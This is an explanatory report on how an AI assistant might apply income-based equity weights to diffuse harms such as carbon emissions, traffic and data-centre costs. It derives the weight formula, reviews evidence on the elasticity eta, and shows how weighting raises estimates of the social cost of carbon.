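# Equity weighting of diffuse harms in an AI assistant's decisions

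## What is an equity weight, and where would an AI assistant use one?

An equity weight is a number, based on a person's income, that multiplies that person's gains and losses in dollars. Poorer people get weights above one and richer people get weights below one, so a dollar of harm counts for more when it falls on a poorer person. Economists also call it a distributional weight or an income weight. They use it in benefit-cost analysis, which adds up in money what a policy gives to some people and takes from others. Its best-known use is in climate economics, where the people who burn the fuel often have very different incomes from the people who suffer the damage.

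An AI assistant that acts for a user faces a small version of the same problem. Language models already complete purchases as shopping assistants and travel concierges, according to *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how such models choose among hotels. Some of those purchases harm people outside the conversation. A developer who wants the assistant to weigh such harms when choosing an option has to decide how to add them up, in particular whether a dollar of harm counts the same no matter who bears it.

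### Harms to people outside the conversation

Economists call a harm of this kind an externality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes it as an uncompensated cost to third parties that neither market prices nor the actor who causes it fully absorb. Penn State's teaching page *Externalities and the Social Cost of Carbon* defines the social cost of a decision as the sum of its private cost, which falls on the person who makes it, and its external cost, which falls on everyone else.

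For an assistant, a third party is anyone affected by its actions who is neither its user nor its provider. Sometimes an action harms one such person. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of apartment leases and concert tickets, which people without an assistant may lose to people who have one. A diffuse harm is instead spread over so many people that each bears only a small part of it, so nobody has much reason to complain, sue or even notice.

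Booking a flight is the standard case, because the plane's carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and affects every country. An assistant that picks the cheapest fare over a slightly more expensive one with lower emissions has made a choice about that harm, even if nobody designed it to. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) includes a test prompt for this choice, with a price and an emissions figure beside each flight.

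Suppose an assistant planning a driver's route finds a short cut through a residential street. One extra car barely affects the residents, but the assistant gives the same advice to every user who asks at that hour, and the street fills up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this kind of repetition in its account of harm by AI agents. It multiplies the probability of a failure by the exposure, the agent's authority to act and what it calls propagation, then sums the product over every party the action reaches. An agent that misreads a page keeps placing bad orders until someone steps in, whereas a clerk who misreads it places only one. In the traffic example, the residents can be harmed even if each piece of advice is right for its user.

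Data centres, which house the computers that run AI models, impose a third kind of diffuse harm. They draw electricity, and most need water for cooling. Faivre and Cen report that the Ohio utility AEP told residential customers to expect their electricity bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Some host communities describe drops in water pressure that interrupt supply, and local taxpayers often pay for upgrades to the grid and the pipes. The burden falls more often on rural and low-income residents, while the demand comes from far away. Faivre and Cen also list pollution among the harms, though they discuss air pollution only briefly, and they concede that AI's share of a data centre's consumption is hard to separate from the rest. Because this harm comes from the computation rather than from what the user buys, a penalty for it would affect how much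 computing the assistant uses on a request, but hardly affect which hotel it picks.

### The assistant's objective

An assistant that serves only its user ignores its effects on everyone else. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals regardless of these effects, and socially aligned if it also takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also criticizes the single-user view for leaving out third parties. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that purely user-aligned assistants could worsen collective action problems, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses when all do so. Such assistants would give many people a powerful way to pursue their own interests without the social norms and concerns about reputation that usually restrain them.

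Korinek and Balwit do not ask for externalities of zero. They want the system to take harms properly into account, so that an action with large benefits and modest harms still goes ahead. A penalty does that. For each option *a*, let the assistant compute

V(a) = B(a) − Σᵢ wᵢ · hᵢ(a)

and choose the option with the highest V. B(a) is the benefit to the user in dollars, net of what the user pays. The letter *i* runs over third parties, hᵢ(a) is the harm in dollars that option *a* does to person *i*, and wᵢ is that person's equity weight. The sign Σ means that the assistant adds up the weighted harms of all third parties. That sum is the penalty.

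If every weight is zero, there is no penalty and the assistant serves only its user. If every weight is one, the penalty works like a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the external cost of an activity. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) recommends this tax as a model for handling the side effects of optimising systems. Equity weights, by contrast, differ from person to person. The formula simplifies by leaving the user's own benefit unweighted, which amounts to placing the user at the income where the weight equals one.

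In the residential street example, suppose the short cut saves the driver time worth $12 and does 50 cents' worth of harm to each of twenty residents through noise and fumes, or $10 in all. If every weight is one, the short cut is worth $2 more than the main road, so the assistant recommends it.

### What a dollar of harm measures

Economists usually measure a harm by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up in money to avoid it (or, for a benefit, to gain it). A known weakness of this measure is that what people would pay depends on what they have, so estimates of damage in dollars generally come out lower for lower-income groups (Prest, Rennels and colleagues 2024, in *Science*). Two neighbours may lose the same hour of sleep, and one may be willing to pay $20 to get it back and the other $5, only because the first has more money.

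Conventional analysis adds these amounts without weighting them. It relies on the Kaldor-Hicks test, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The short cut passes because the driver gains $12 and the residents lose $10 in total, so the driver could compensate them all and keep $2. But the driver doesn't pay them. Prest and colleagues observe that compensation is rare in practice even for public policy, and it is hard to see how an assistant would send 50 cents to each of twenty households.

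Part of the increase in electricity bills near a data centre may be what Korinek and Balwit call a pecuniary externality, an effect that works through market prices. When the price of power rises, the household's loss is the seller's gain, and under Kaldor-Hicks the two cancel. With equity weights, there is a net loss if the household is poorer than the power company's owners. Building new lines and substations uses up real resources, so its cost counts as a loss under either method.

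No assistant could list the people harmed by the flight, let alone ask what each would pay. It can instead use the social cost of carbon, which is the estimated money value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency put it at $190 in December 2023. This harm is very diffuse. Divided among the roughly eight billion people now alive, $190 comes to about two millionths of a cent each, and less if we also count future people, who will bear much of the damage.

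The social cost of carbon is already a sum of harms to third parties, so an assistant would only have to multiply it by the tonnes emitted. Equity weights would be applied when calculating the social cost itself. Prest and colleagues weight the damage in each country by that country's income before adding it up. They write about government regulation, so applying their figure to an assistant's decisions is an extension, but the arithmetic would be the same. The residential street has no ready-made figure, so a developer would need to estimate both the harm and the residents' incomes.

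### The weight formula

The usual equity weight is

wᵢ = (yᵢ / y_ref)^(−η)

where yᵢ is the person's income and y_ref is the reference income, the income at which the weight equals one. The Greek letter η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, which sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. The formula follows from the assumption that a dollar does less for a person who already has many. Because the exponent is negative, an income below the reference gives a weight above one.

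Prest and colleagues give 1 to 2 as the typical range for η. They take their main value, 1.4, from the 2023 edition of Circular A-4, the US government's guidelines for analysing regulations. That edition used the median American income as the reference. At η = 1.4, a person with half the reference income has a weight of (1/2)^(−1.4), or 2.64, so a $10 harm to that person counts as about $26. The table applies the formula to a $10 harm at other incomes and values of η.

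| Income of the person harmed | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the reference | $5.00 | $3.79 | $2.50 |
| Equal to the reference | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Half the reference | $20.00 | $26.39 | $40.00 |
| One third of the reference | $30.00 | $46.56 | $90.00 |
| One tenth of the reference | $100.00 | $251.19 | $1,000.00 |

The choice of η changes the answer modestly for incomes near the reference, but by a factor of ten for incomes at a tenth of the reference. The choice matters a great deal for carbon because the median American income is above the 90th percentile worldwide, so most of the people harmed by a tonne of carbon dioxide are in the lower rows.

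On the residential street, the weights reverse the decision even though the traffic is the same. If all twenty residents have half the reference income, the penalty rises from $10 to about $26. The short cut is then roughly $14 worse than the main road, so the assistant keeps the driver on the main road.

### Standing, income and vulnerability

People who argue about equity weights often run together three questions that enter the formula at different points.

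Standing is the question of whether a person's gains and losses count at all. Prest and colleagues describe three ways a US analysis could treat people abroad: leave them out, count them with a weight of one, or count them with income weights, most of which would exceed one. They note that switching from leaving foreigners out to counting them equally can change the social cost of carbon by an order of magnitude, and that switching from equal to income weights can matter about as much. So someone who finds a weighted figure absurdly high may be objecting to the inclusion of foreigners rather than to the weights, and would then object to the unweighted global figure too. Changing η would not settle that disagreement, because it is about standing.

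Income enters through the weight wᵢ.

Vulnerability enters through the harm hᵢ. Exhaust fumes do more damage to a resident with asthma than to a neighbour with healthy lungs, and a good estimate of the harm will already reflect that. A rich resident with asthma may have a large harm and a small weight, while a poor resident in good health may have a small harm and a large weight. A developer who estimates a larger harm for the asthmatic and then also raises the weight because asthmatics are vulnerable has counted the asthma twice. But poverty can legitimately affect both terms. A family that cannot afford air conditioning suffers more from a heatwave, which belongs in hᵢ, and each dollar it loses matters more to it, which belongs in wᵢ.

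### Proposals for AI systems

A search of research papers and the open web found no developer or author who proposes equity weights in an assistant's objective, and no evidence that any deployed assistant uses them. Such a proposal may still exist, because the search did not cover developers' own specification documents. The search did find a few related ideas.

*Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) is the closest work, though it concerns the price of AI rather than its behaviour. It asks how an AI company that cares about society should price its product. The imagined firm maximises a sum of profit, household welfare and labour-market stability, and the welfare term gives more weight to poor households than to rich ones. These weights have little effect. Across 525 occupations, the gains from cheap access far outweigh the distributional concerns, because the losses are not concentrated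 among low-income workers. That result depends on who loses from automation in the United States, so it is no guide to the harms of carbon emissions, which fall mostly on people poorer than the median American.

Other proposals build a concern for the worse off into the AI system's own goal, but measure something other than income. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) have the system promote people's power, meaning roughly the number of different goals each person could attain, and count a gain for a less powerful person for more. In the simplest case, where a person can bring about *k* goals with certainty, the value of one more goal falls as a power of *k*. The income weight has the same mathematical form, with income in place of *k*. An appendix to *Eigenism* (2026), an ethical theory for both humans and AI systems, does something similar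 with well-being.

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) borrows the social welfare function from economics, a rule that combines the well-being of all individuals into one ranking of outcomes. The function lets a planner choose how much each person's outcome counts, but the paper covers learning systems in general rather than AI assistants. Korinek and Balwit also discuss social welfare functions as goals for AI, but mainly as an ideal benchmark. They think members of a society disagree about too much for anyone to write down a complete ranking, and that a bad welfare function does harm even when its designers mean well.

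*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) uses an objective that looks very similar to the assistant's formula. The objective adds client benefit, economic value and social benefit and subtracts expected harm, each with its own weight. These weights apply to categories, not to people, so a given amount of harm counts the same whether it falls on a rich person or a poor one. The paper states that the weights are governance decisions, which accountable authorities should document, approve and review.

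## Why might a dollar of harm count for more when a poorer person bears it?

Economists give two reasons. Losing a dollar hurts a poorer person more, and willingness to pay understates harms to poor people. The same weight formula applies in both cases, but a developer needs to distinguish the reasons because some harms call for a weight for only one of them.

### Deriving the weight

The derivation starts from a utilitarian social welfare function, which adds up everyone's well-being and treats a unit of it the same whoever enjoys it:

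W = Σᵢ u(yᵢ)

The function u turns a person's income y into well-being, or utility. The standard choice in climate economics is

u(y) = y^(1−η) / (1 − η)

with the natural logarithm of y taking its place when η equals 1. Marginal utility is the slope of this function, meaning the extra well-being that one more dollar brings. Differentiating gives

u′(y) = y^(−η)

which also holds at η = 1, since the slope of the logarithm is 1/y. A one percent rise in income lowers marginal utility by about η percent at every income, which is why economists say that the elasticity is constant.

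A small loss of hᵢ dollars therefore lowers W by about yᵢ^(−η) · hᵢ. That amount is in units of well-being, while the assistant's formula needs dollars. Dividing by marginal utility at the reference income makes the conversion:

yᵢ^(−η) · hᵢ / y_ref^(−η) = (yᵢ / y_ref)^(−η) · hᵢ

The factor in front of hᵢ is the equity weight. The weighted harm is the dollar loss that would hurt a person with the reference income as much as hᵢ hurts person i.

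Because the derivation uses a slope, it is accurate only for losses that are small relative to income, as diffuse harms are almost by definition. Fifty cents' worth of noise leaves a household about as rich as before, so its marginal utility barely changes. In *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not*, a critique of the US weights, Viscusi (2024) points out that when the stakes are small, any difference between two people's weights has to come from their starting incomes, since the policy hardly changes those incomes.

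At η = 1, losing one percent of income counts the same for everyone, so a $200 loss to someone with an income of $20,000 counts as much as a $2,000 loss to someone with an income of $200,000. When η is above 1, a one percent loss counts for more if the poorer person bears it. When η is between 0 and 1, a one percent loss counts for less if the poorer person bears it, but each dollar they lose still counts for more than a dollar lost by the richer person.

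Nothing in these steps favours the poor as such. A utilitarian weights their dollars more heavily only because a dollar buys them more well-being.

### Harms that start out too small

Prest and colleagues treat the limits of willingness to pay as a separate reason for weighting. Suppose a harm reduces everyone's well-being by the same amount, x. To avoid it, a person will pay up to the amount of money that would bring them x in well-being, so willingness to pay is x / u′(y), or x · y^η. With η = 1, someone with four times the income will pay four times as much to avoid the same suffering. Multiplying by the equity weight cancels y^η and leaves x · y_ref^η, which is the same for everyone.

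One of the two neighbours would pay $20 to get back a lost hour of sleep, and the other would pay $5. If the first has twice the reference income, the second has half of it, and η is 1, their weights are 0.5 and 2, so each lost hour counts as $10. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, defends weighting as a way to remove a bias against people on low incomes.

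The cancellation is exact only if willingness to pay rises with income at the rate η. At η = 1.4, the weighted hours come to $7.58 for the richer neighbour and $13.20 for the poorer one. If both had lost the same well-being, the poorer neighbour, with a quarter of the income, should have offered only about $2.87. The actual offer of $5 may mean that the poorer neighbour suffered more, or that 1.4 is too high for this kind of harm.

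Some harms have the same dollar value whether a poor household or a rich one bears them. If demand from a data centre adds $27 to every electricity bill, both households would pay $27 to avoid the increase. The case for giving the poor household's loss more weight then rests entirely on how much $27 matters to each.

The opposite mistake is to apply equity weights to an estimate that already removes the effect of income. Suppose a developer prices an hour of lost sleep at $12.50 for everyone, the average of the two neighbours' offers. Full equity weights at η = 1 would then value the richer neighbour's hour at $6.25 and the poorer neighbour's at $25, as if the poorer neighbour had lost four times as much. Government agencies face the same problem when they put one value on every life. So before applying a weight, a developer has to find out how the harm was estimated.

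### Giving priority to the worse off

Some philosophers and economists think that the utilitarian sum leaves something out. Prioritarianism holds that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is, even after allowing for the fact that a dollar buys the poor more well-being. In 2017 Adler, Anthoff and colleagues, in *Priority for the Worse Off and the Social Cost of Carbon*, turned this view into a formula for climate policy. For individuals it reads

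W = Σᵢ [u(cᵢ) − u(c_zero)]^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

or the sum of the logarithms of the bracketed terms when γ is 1. Here c is consumption, the money a person spends on goods and services, for which income often stands in. The Greek letter γ (gamma) sets how much priority the worse off receive, and at γ = 0 the formula becomes utilitarian again. An extra dollar for person *i* now raises W by

[u(cᵢ) − u(c_zero)]^(−γ) · cᵢ^(−η)

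The second factor is the marginal utility from the utilitarian derivation. The first is the extra priority, which grows as well-being falls.

The formula needs a zero point, c_zero, because utility has no natural one. If a function u describes a person's choices between gambles, then so does any function that multiplies u by a positive number and adds a constant. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility makes no difference to a utilitarian, since it raises every total equally, but it can greatly change how much extra weight a prioritarian gives the worse off. Suppose two people have well-being of 1 and 2. At γ = 1, a gain for the worse-off person counts twice as much as an equal gain for the other. If 10 is added to both scores, it counts only 9 percent more, although neither person's life has changed.

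Adler and colleagues set the zero point for well-being at a level of consumption and measure upward from there. For the formula to work, that level must be above $0 and below the consumption of the poorest person in the analysis. They mainly use $500 a year, roughly the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, reasoning that a person's survival is at risk below subsistence. A person's priority rises without limit as their consumption falls towards the zero point.

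These choices can affect the weight more than anything else does. Suppose the reference person consumes $40,000 a year, and take Adler and colleagues' central values of 1 for η, 1 for γ and $500 for the zero. Someone who consumes half as much as the reference person then has a weight of about 2.4, compared with 2 under utilitarianism. At a tenth of the reference person's consumption the weight is 21 instead of 10, and at $1,000 a year it is about 253 instead of 40. Lowering the zero from $500 to $1 cuts the weight at a tenth of the reference person's consumption from 21 to about 13.

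No measurement can settle γ or the zero, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that both are ethical judgments. To choose γ, they suggest asking people what share of well-being they would accept losing in a small transfer from one person to another who is half as well off. Someone who would accept a loss of up to 50 percent has a γ of 1. A limit of 75 percent corresponds to 2, and 88 percent to about 3. Most people would find it hard to answer confidently in units of well-being, but a developer who adopted a prioritarian penalty for an assistant would have to answer on behalf of every user.

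### One parameter with three roles

A utilitarian needs only η, but economists use it for several purposes. Prest and colleagues distinguish three: measuring aversion to risk, discounting benefits to future people who will probably be richer, and, in equity weights, comparing people with different incomes today. The mathematics is the same for all three, because a dollar is worth less when its recipient is richer, but the evidence differs, and much of it comes from the first two uses.

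Estimates of u usually come from the choices people make about risk. Adler and colleagues explain that drawing conclusions about well-being from those choices depends on a premise they call "Bernoulli", which says that a gamble is exactly as good for a person as the average well-being it offers. On that premise, someone who turns down a fair bet does so because losing the money would hurt them more than winning it would help, so the choice reveals the slope of u.

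A person on $50,000 is offered an even chance of doubling that income or seeing it fall. With η = 1, the person will accept the gamble if the income would fall no lower than $25,000. The lowest acceptable income rises to about $29,000 with η = 1.4 and about $33,300 with η = 2. According to Adler and colleagues, studies of such choices often put η between 0.5 and 3, the range climate economists also use.

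If people dislike uncertainty for its own sake, the premise fails and these studies overstate η. Investors' behavior in financial markets suggests that they do. In *The social cost of carbon with intragenerational inequality and economic uncertainty*, Van der Ploeg, Emmerling and Groom (2023) use a separate value for each role of η. From earlier research they take 1 for inequality between people and 1.5 for inequality over time. For risk they use about 7.1, the aversion that would explain the extra return investors demand on risky assets. A person with that much aversion would risk at most about $5,300 of a $50,000 income for an even chance of gaining another $50,000.

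A value of 7.1 is too high to use in an equity weight. With it, a dollar lost by someone at half the reference income would count as about $137, and a dollar lost by someone at a tenth of that income would count as more than $12 million. So an estimate based on choices about risk can be used in a utilitarian weight only if those choices plausibly reflect the value of money to a household and the Bernoulli premise holds.

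Estimates from the second role have a different weakness. Economists often set the discount rate, which converts future dollars into present ones, by the simple Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + η · g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption and ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount future well-being only because it is in the future. With growth of 2 percent a year and η = 1.4, the second term contributes 2.8 percentage points. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed over 200 experts about the discount rate and its components, and Prest and colleagues cite that survey for their usual η range of 1 to 2. But most of the experts did not follow the Ramsey rule when they recommended a rate. Their answers are fair evidence of professional opinion on discounting, but weak evidence about what a dollar is worth to two people who are alive at the same time.

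One can still argue on ethical grounds that an income gap deserves the same treatment whether it lies between neighbours or between generations. Anyone who accepts that principle may use a value of η from one role in another, but the justification for doing so is the principle, and the survey supplies only the value.

### How large is η?

Most of these difficulties also affect the US figure of 1.4. Prest and colleagues say it came from a review of evidence on people's aversion to risk, their time preferences and other factors. According to Viscusi, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that wrote Circular A-4, gives no basis for the number in the circular but refers readers to a separate explanation, which mentions six lines of evidence. They include three estimates of how fast people's willingness to pay for safety rises with income, drawn from surveys about hypothetical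 choices. The office also considered a meta-analysis by Acland and David Greenberg that arrived at 1.6, but set that result aside because it included 75 duplicate estimates.

Viscusi concludes that 1.4 was a judgment call that no other researcher could replicate. He is a hostile critic, but his complaint about replication looks fair if his description is accurate. It doesn't show that 1.4 is wrong, though, and the number falls within the range of 1.2 to 2.0 that Acland cites from recent meta-analysis.

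Other studies directly estimate how much inequality societies will tolerate. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2024), in *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, collected 435 estimates from 24 publications, excluding studies that rely only on risk or on saving. They found that studies of domestic policy support η values between 1 and 4, while studies of foreign aid support values from just above zero to 1.

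Many of these studies use some form of the leaky bucket, a thought experiment that the economist Arthur Okun devised in 1975. A dollar moves from a person on $5,000 to a person on $1,000, and part of it leaks away. The largest leak that someone will accept reveals that person's η. The transfer is worthwhile if at least 20 cents arrives at η = 1, about 11 cents at η = 1.4, and about 45 cents at η = 0.5.

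Other studies work backwards from taxes. Some assume that a tax schedule takes the same amount of utility from every taxpayer and solve for the η that makes this true. A tax that takes the same percentage from everyone implies η = 1, and a more progressive tax implies a higher value. Others estimate how much a government must dislike inequality to accept the loss of work that its taxes cause.

Estimates of η from whole tax systems or national income distributions mostly fall between 1 and 2, while those from transfers between identified people or countries mostly fall below 1. Del Campo and colleagues also derive values between 0.52 and 0.74 from education aid to Zambia, where reported leakage ran from 89 to 94 percent for the donor countries they could use.

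They suggest that people resist a transfer more when they can see exactly who loses, and that voters may care more about equality at home than abroad. One study they cite fits only the first explanation, because it found values between 2 and 3 using questions about worldwide incomes that named no donors or recipients.

Using any of this evidence means assuming that existing policies or stated opinions reflect what is right. Del Campo and colleagues call that assumption "heroic", since every government's policy could be unjust. The aid figures also depend on treating the leakage that occurred as the most that donors would accept. Donors may not have known about it. If they did, they might have accepted more, so the figures are better read as lower limits.

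Ethical principles give looser guidance. Del Campo and colleagues list several that economists have translated into values of η. Under the mildest, a transfer from a rich person to a poor person is an improvement if no money is lost and the poor person does not end up the richer of the two. This requires only that η be positive. Under a stronger principle, it is an improvement to cut a rich person's consumption by any percentage and raise a poor person's by the same percentage, which requires an η above 2. Most of the principles support an η of 1 or more, and none sets a maximum.

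The table shows what the disagreement does to the weights. It includes 0.7 as a value typical of the foreign aid estimates.

| Income of the person harmed | η = 0.7 | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the reference | 5.0 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| Half the reference | 1.6 | 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Twice the reference | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

For local harms, the choice of η often won't matter. The short cut through the residential street saves the driver $12 and does $10 of harm, so the assistant recommends the main road if the harm's weight is above 1.2. If the residents have half the reference income, every η above about 0.26 gives such a weight, including all the values in the table. The choice matters more when the residents' income is closer to the reference. If they have four fifths of the reference income, the penalty is $11.69 at η = 0.7, so the assistant recommends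 the short cut. At η = 1 the penalty is $12.50, so it recommends the main road.

The evidence is thinnest for harms to very poor people, where the choice of weights matters most. Acland writes that economists know little about marginal utility outside an income range of roughly $14,000 to $140,000, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. He recommends capping the weights at 5 and setting a floor of 0.2, partly because critics could otherwise say that the interests of the poorest outweigh everyone else's. Weights for very rich households are just as awkward. Viscusi calculates that with a median household income of $75,000 and η = 1.4, a household with an income of $1 million has a weight of less than 0.03, so harm to it barely affects the analysis.

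Acland admits that his limits are arbitrary. They may matter little in the United States, where about 85 percent of households fall within the range. But in a penalty for carbon emissions, a maximum weight of 5 would treat someone at a tenth of the reference income the same as someone at a hundredth, which would remove much of the reason for weighting.

### Do people share one utility function?

The derivation gave everyone the same function u. Viscusi objects that people differ, and that the data could not reveal a common scale even if they did not. Researchers can estimate a person's utility only in the form a + b · u(y), where the scale factor b is arbitrary. When they compare the same person at two incomes, b cancels. When they compare two people it stays, and the weight becomes

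(bᵢ / b_ref) · (yᵢ / y_ref)^(−η)

If a person with twice the reference income also has twice the scale factor, then at η = 1 the weight is 1 rather than 0.5, and the case for discounting that person's losses disappears. We can't tell from people's choices between gambles whether their scale factors differ in this way. Viscusi adds that his earlier estimates of workers' utility functions varied with education and experience, and that well-being depends on many things besides income.

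Viscusi is right that people differ, but for diffuse harms the differences need not matter. An assistant adds up harms to twenty households, or to billions of people, so it doesn't have to know how much one particular resident minds losing a dollar. If b, the scale factor on a person's utility, varies for reasons unrelated to income, the variation averages out and leaves the ordinary formula. The weights are wrong only if b tends to rise or fall with income. To cancel them entirely at η = 1.4, a person with ten times the income would need a b 25 times as large, and Viscusi offers no evidence of anything like that. The Negishi weights in some climate models have much the same effect, because they give more weight to the utility of the rich. Adler and colleagues mention that researchers could also let η vary from person to person, but nobody had tried this in climate economics when they wrote.

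Averaging does not answer the deeper doubt about whether well-being can be compared between people at all. A supporter of weights can reply by no longer claiming to measure well-being. Del Campo and colleagues do this by applying the social welfare function directly to people's consumption. They treat η as society's aversion to inequality, a value judgment that requires no theory of people's mental states. Two people with the same income then get the same weight for the same reason that they owe the same tax.

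Viscusi thinks policy should follow the social welfare function that society actually holds, and he sees no good reason to think the US formula is that function. The tax studies are a partial answer to this objection, since democracies do seem to give up some total income for more equality.

However, if η expresses a social norm, as this reply assumes, then evidence about insurance and investment no longer bears on it, and most of the known support for 1.4 no longer applies. Priority for the worse off can't be added as a further adjustment either, because a social aversion to inequality already includes it. The relevant evidence is then how people treat inequality between themselves and others. That evidence supports values of 1 to 2 within a country and may support values below 1 for harms that cross borders.

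## How much do equity weights raise the social cost of carbon?

Prest and colleagues estimate that equity weights raise the social cost of carbon by a factor of nearly 8 when η = 1.4 and the median American income is the reference. The factor is about 4 with η = 1 and more than 25 with η = 2, so uncertainty about η makes the weighted cost uncertain too. If η is below 1, as evidence from foreign aid suggests for harms that cross borders, the factor is between 1 and 4.

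### The GIVE estimate

The estimate comes from the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator, or GIVE, one of three models behind the Environmental Protection Agency's $190 estimate. Like similar models, GIVE combines projections of population and income with a climate model and formulas that convert warming into dollar losses. To price a tonne, economists run such a model twice, the second time with slightly higher emissions, and record how much worse off each country is in each later year. They then discount those losses to the present and add them up. Without equity weights, GIVE's central estimate is $185 a tonne.

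Prest and colleagues add equity weights by multiplying each country's losses by that country's weight before summing them. Everyone in a country gets the same weight, so a poor American gets a weight of one and a rich Nigerian gets Nigeria's high weight.

With η = 1.4 and a pure rate of time preference (ρ) of 0.1 percent, the weighted figure is more than $1,300 a tonne. The 2006 Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, used the same ρ on the grounds that people's well-being matters equally whenever they are born. With a ρ of 1.5 percent, which the economist William Nordhaus has used, the weighted figure is $400.

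Equity weights raise the social cost of carbon so much because carbon dioxide mostly harms people with incomes below the American median. With that median as the reference, almost every country gets a weight above one. If a regulation affects only Americans, half of them are above the median and half below, so the effects of the weights partly offset each other.

An assistant that used these figures would make some ordinary purchases differently. Suppose one flight costs $60 more than another and emits 0.2 tonnes less carbon dioxide, and the user's own dollars again have a weight of one. At $185 a tonne, the carbon saving is worth $37, so the assistant books the cheaper flight. At the weighted figures of $400 and $1,300 a tonne, the saving is worth $80 and $260, so in both cases the assistant books the cleaner flight.

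### What the factor of eight measures

Dividing $1,300 by $185 gives about 7, which is close to the reported factor only by coincidence, because the two figures differ in discounting as well as weights. The $185 comes from GIVE's default settings, and the $1,300 from η = 1.4 and a ρ of 0.1 percent. To isolate the effect of the weights, Prest and colleagues keep η and ρ the same in both calculations and set every country's weight to one in the second.

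The difference matters more at the other end of their range. Weights still raise the social cost of carbon by a factor of about 8 there, but comparing $400 with $185 would suggest that they little more than double it, because the higher ρ lowers the unweighted figure too. Dividing by the factor implies an unweighted figure of roughly $165 with a ρ of 0.1 percent and only about $50 with a ρ of 1.5 percent.

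Prest and colleagues find that the factor is nearly the same for every ρ they try. That makes sense because the factor is the average weight across all the damage, with each dollar counted at its discounted value. Changing ρ alters how much later damage counts, but has much less effect on which countries suffer it.

An average weight of 8 at η = 1.4 is the weight given to a person whose income is about 23 percent of the American median. The factors at η = 1 and η = 2 correspond to incomes of about 25 percent and less than 20 percent of that median. The equivalent income falls as η rises because the poorest countries increasingly dominate the average.

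Because the factor is an average of the weights, it could not exceed 5 if a developer adopted Acland's proposed maximum weight of 5. The factor of nearly 8 would then be impossible. At η = 1.4, the limit would apply to every country with less than about 32 percent of the reference income.

The $190 estimate was more than three times the previous official US figure, mainly because the government lowered the discount rate from 3 to 2 percent. That change attracted far more public attention than equity weights, although equity weights have a larger effect.

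### Earlier estimates

Economists had earlier found increases of this size with cruder models. In *Discounting and distributional considerations in the context of global warming*, Azar and Sterner (1996, reprinted 2017) assumed that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost both rich and poor countries 1.5 percent of their income. They set ρ to zero and η to 1.

Azar and Sterner estimated the social cost of carbon at $260 to $590 per tonne of carbon, depending on whether they counted damage over 300 years or 1,000. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so this is about $71 to $161 per tonne of carbon dioxide in the money of the time. Their estimate was 50 to 100 times the one from Nordhaus's DICE model. They attribute the gap almost entirely to discounting, the weight on damage in poor countries and a better model of the carbon cycle, so equity weights alone don't explain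 it.

Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1997), in *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages*, used a more general formula in which aversion to risk can differ from aversion to inequality. They weighted the total damage from climate change rather than the damage from one more tonne of emissions, so their results cannot be compared with a social cost of carbon.

Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol gave a fuller set of estimates in *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change* (2007; published in a journal in 2009). They considered Azar and Sterner's model too simple for a reliable global estimate because it had only two regions. Their own model, FUND, had sixteen, and they ran it with five scenarios for future population and growth. They used the average American income in 2000 as the reference.

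With η = 1 and ρ = 0, weighting raised the estimate in FUND's default scenario from about $20 to $299 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Across the five scenarios, the increase was roughly 10 to 15 times. At the same η, Prest and colleagues found a much smaller increase, about 4 times, though they describe their result as similar to earlier ones. Part of the reason may be the reference income, because average income in the United States is higher than median income and so gives everyone else a larger weight. The two models also distribute the damage differently.

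The results were much less regular with a ρ of 3 percent. FUND includes some benefits from warming, and at that rate they slightly outweighed the damage in all five scenarios, so one more tonne appeared to do a little good. Equity weights increased this net benefit in three scenarios, reduced it in one and turned it into net damage in the last, where relatively small losses in sub-Saharan Africa received a very high weight. When a model contains both gains and losses, weighting can move the figure in either direction, and the factor is no longer an average weight.

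Anthoff and colleagues also corrected a mistake in estimates that Tol published in 1999. Tol had compared each person harmed in the future with the average person in the world in the same year, but then discounted the result using income growth in the harmed person's region. He should have used growth in world average income. In the scenario with the fastest growth, the correction roughly doubled the estimate, from about $7 to $14 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

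In the same scenario, switching the reference region from the United States to sub-Saharan Africa cut the equity-weighted social cost of carbon from about $73 to less than $1. If the analyst weights the costs of cutting emissions in the same way, the switch changes only the units, but readers still need to know the reference region to interpret a weighted figure.

### Why a higher η can lower the estimate

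One might expect the weighted social cost of carbon to rise steadily with η. Prest and colleagues find instead that it first falls and then rises, so a graph of it is shaped like a U. Anthoff and colleagues' derivation helps to explain why. It multiplies each dollar of damage in country *i* and year *t* by

(y_ref / yᵢₜ)^η / (1 + ρ)^t

where y_ref is the reference income today and yᵢₜ is the country's income in the year of the damage. Raising η therefore increases the value of the damage if the people harmed will be poorer than a typical American is today. If they will be richer, it reduces the value.

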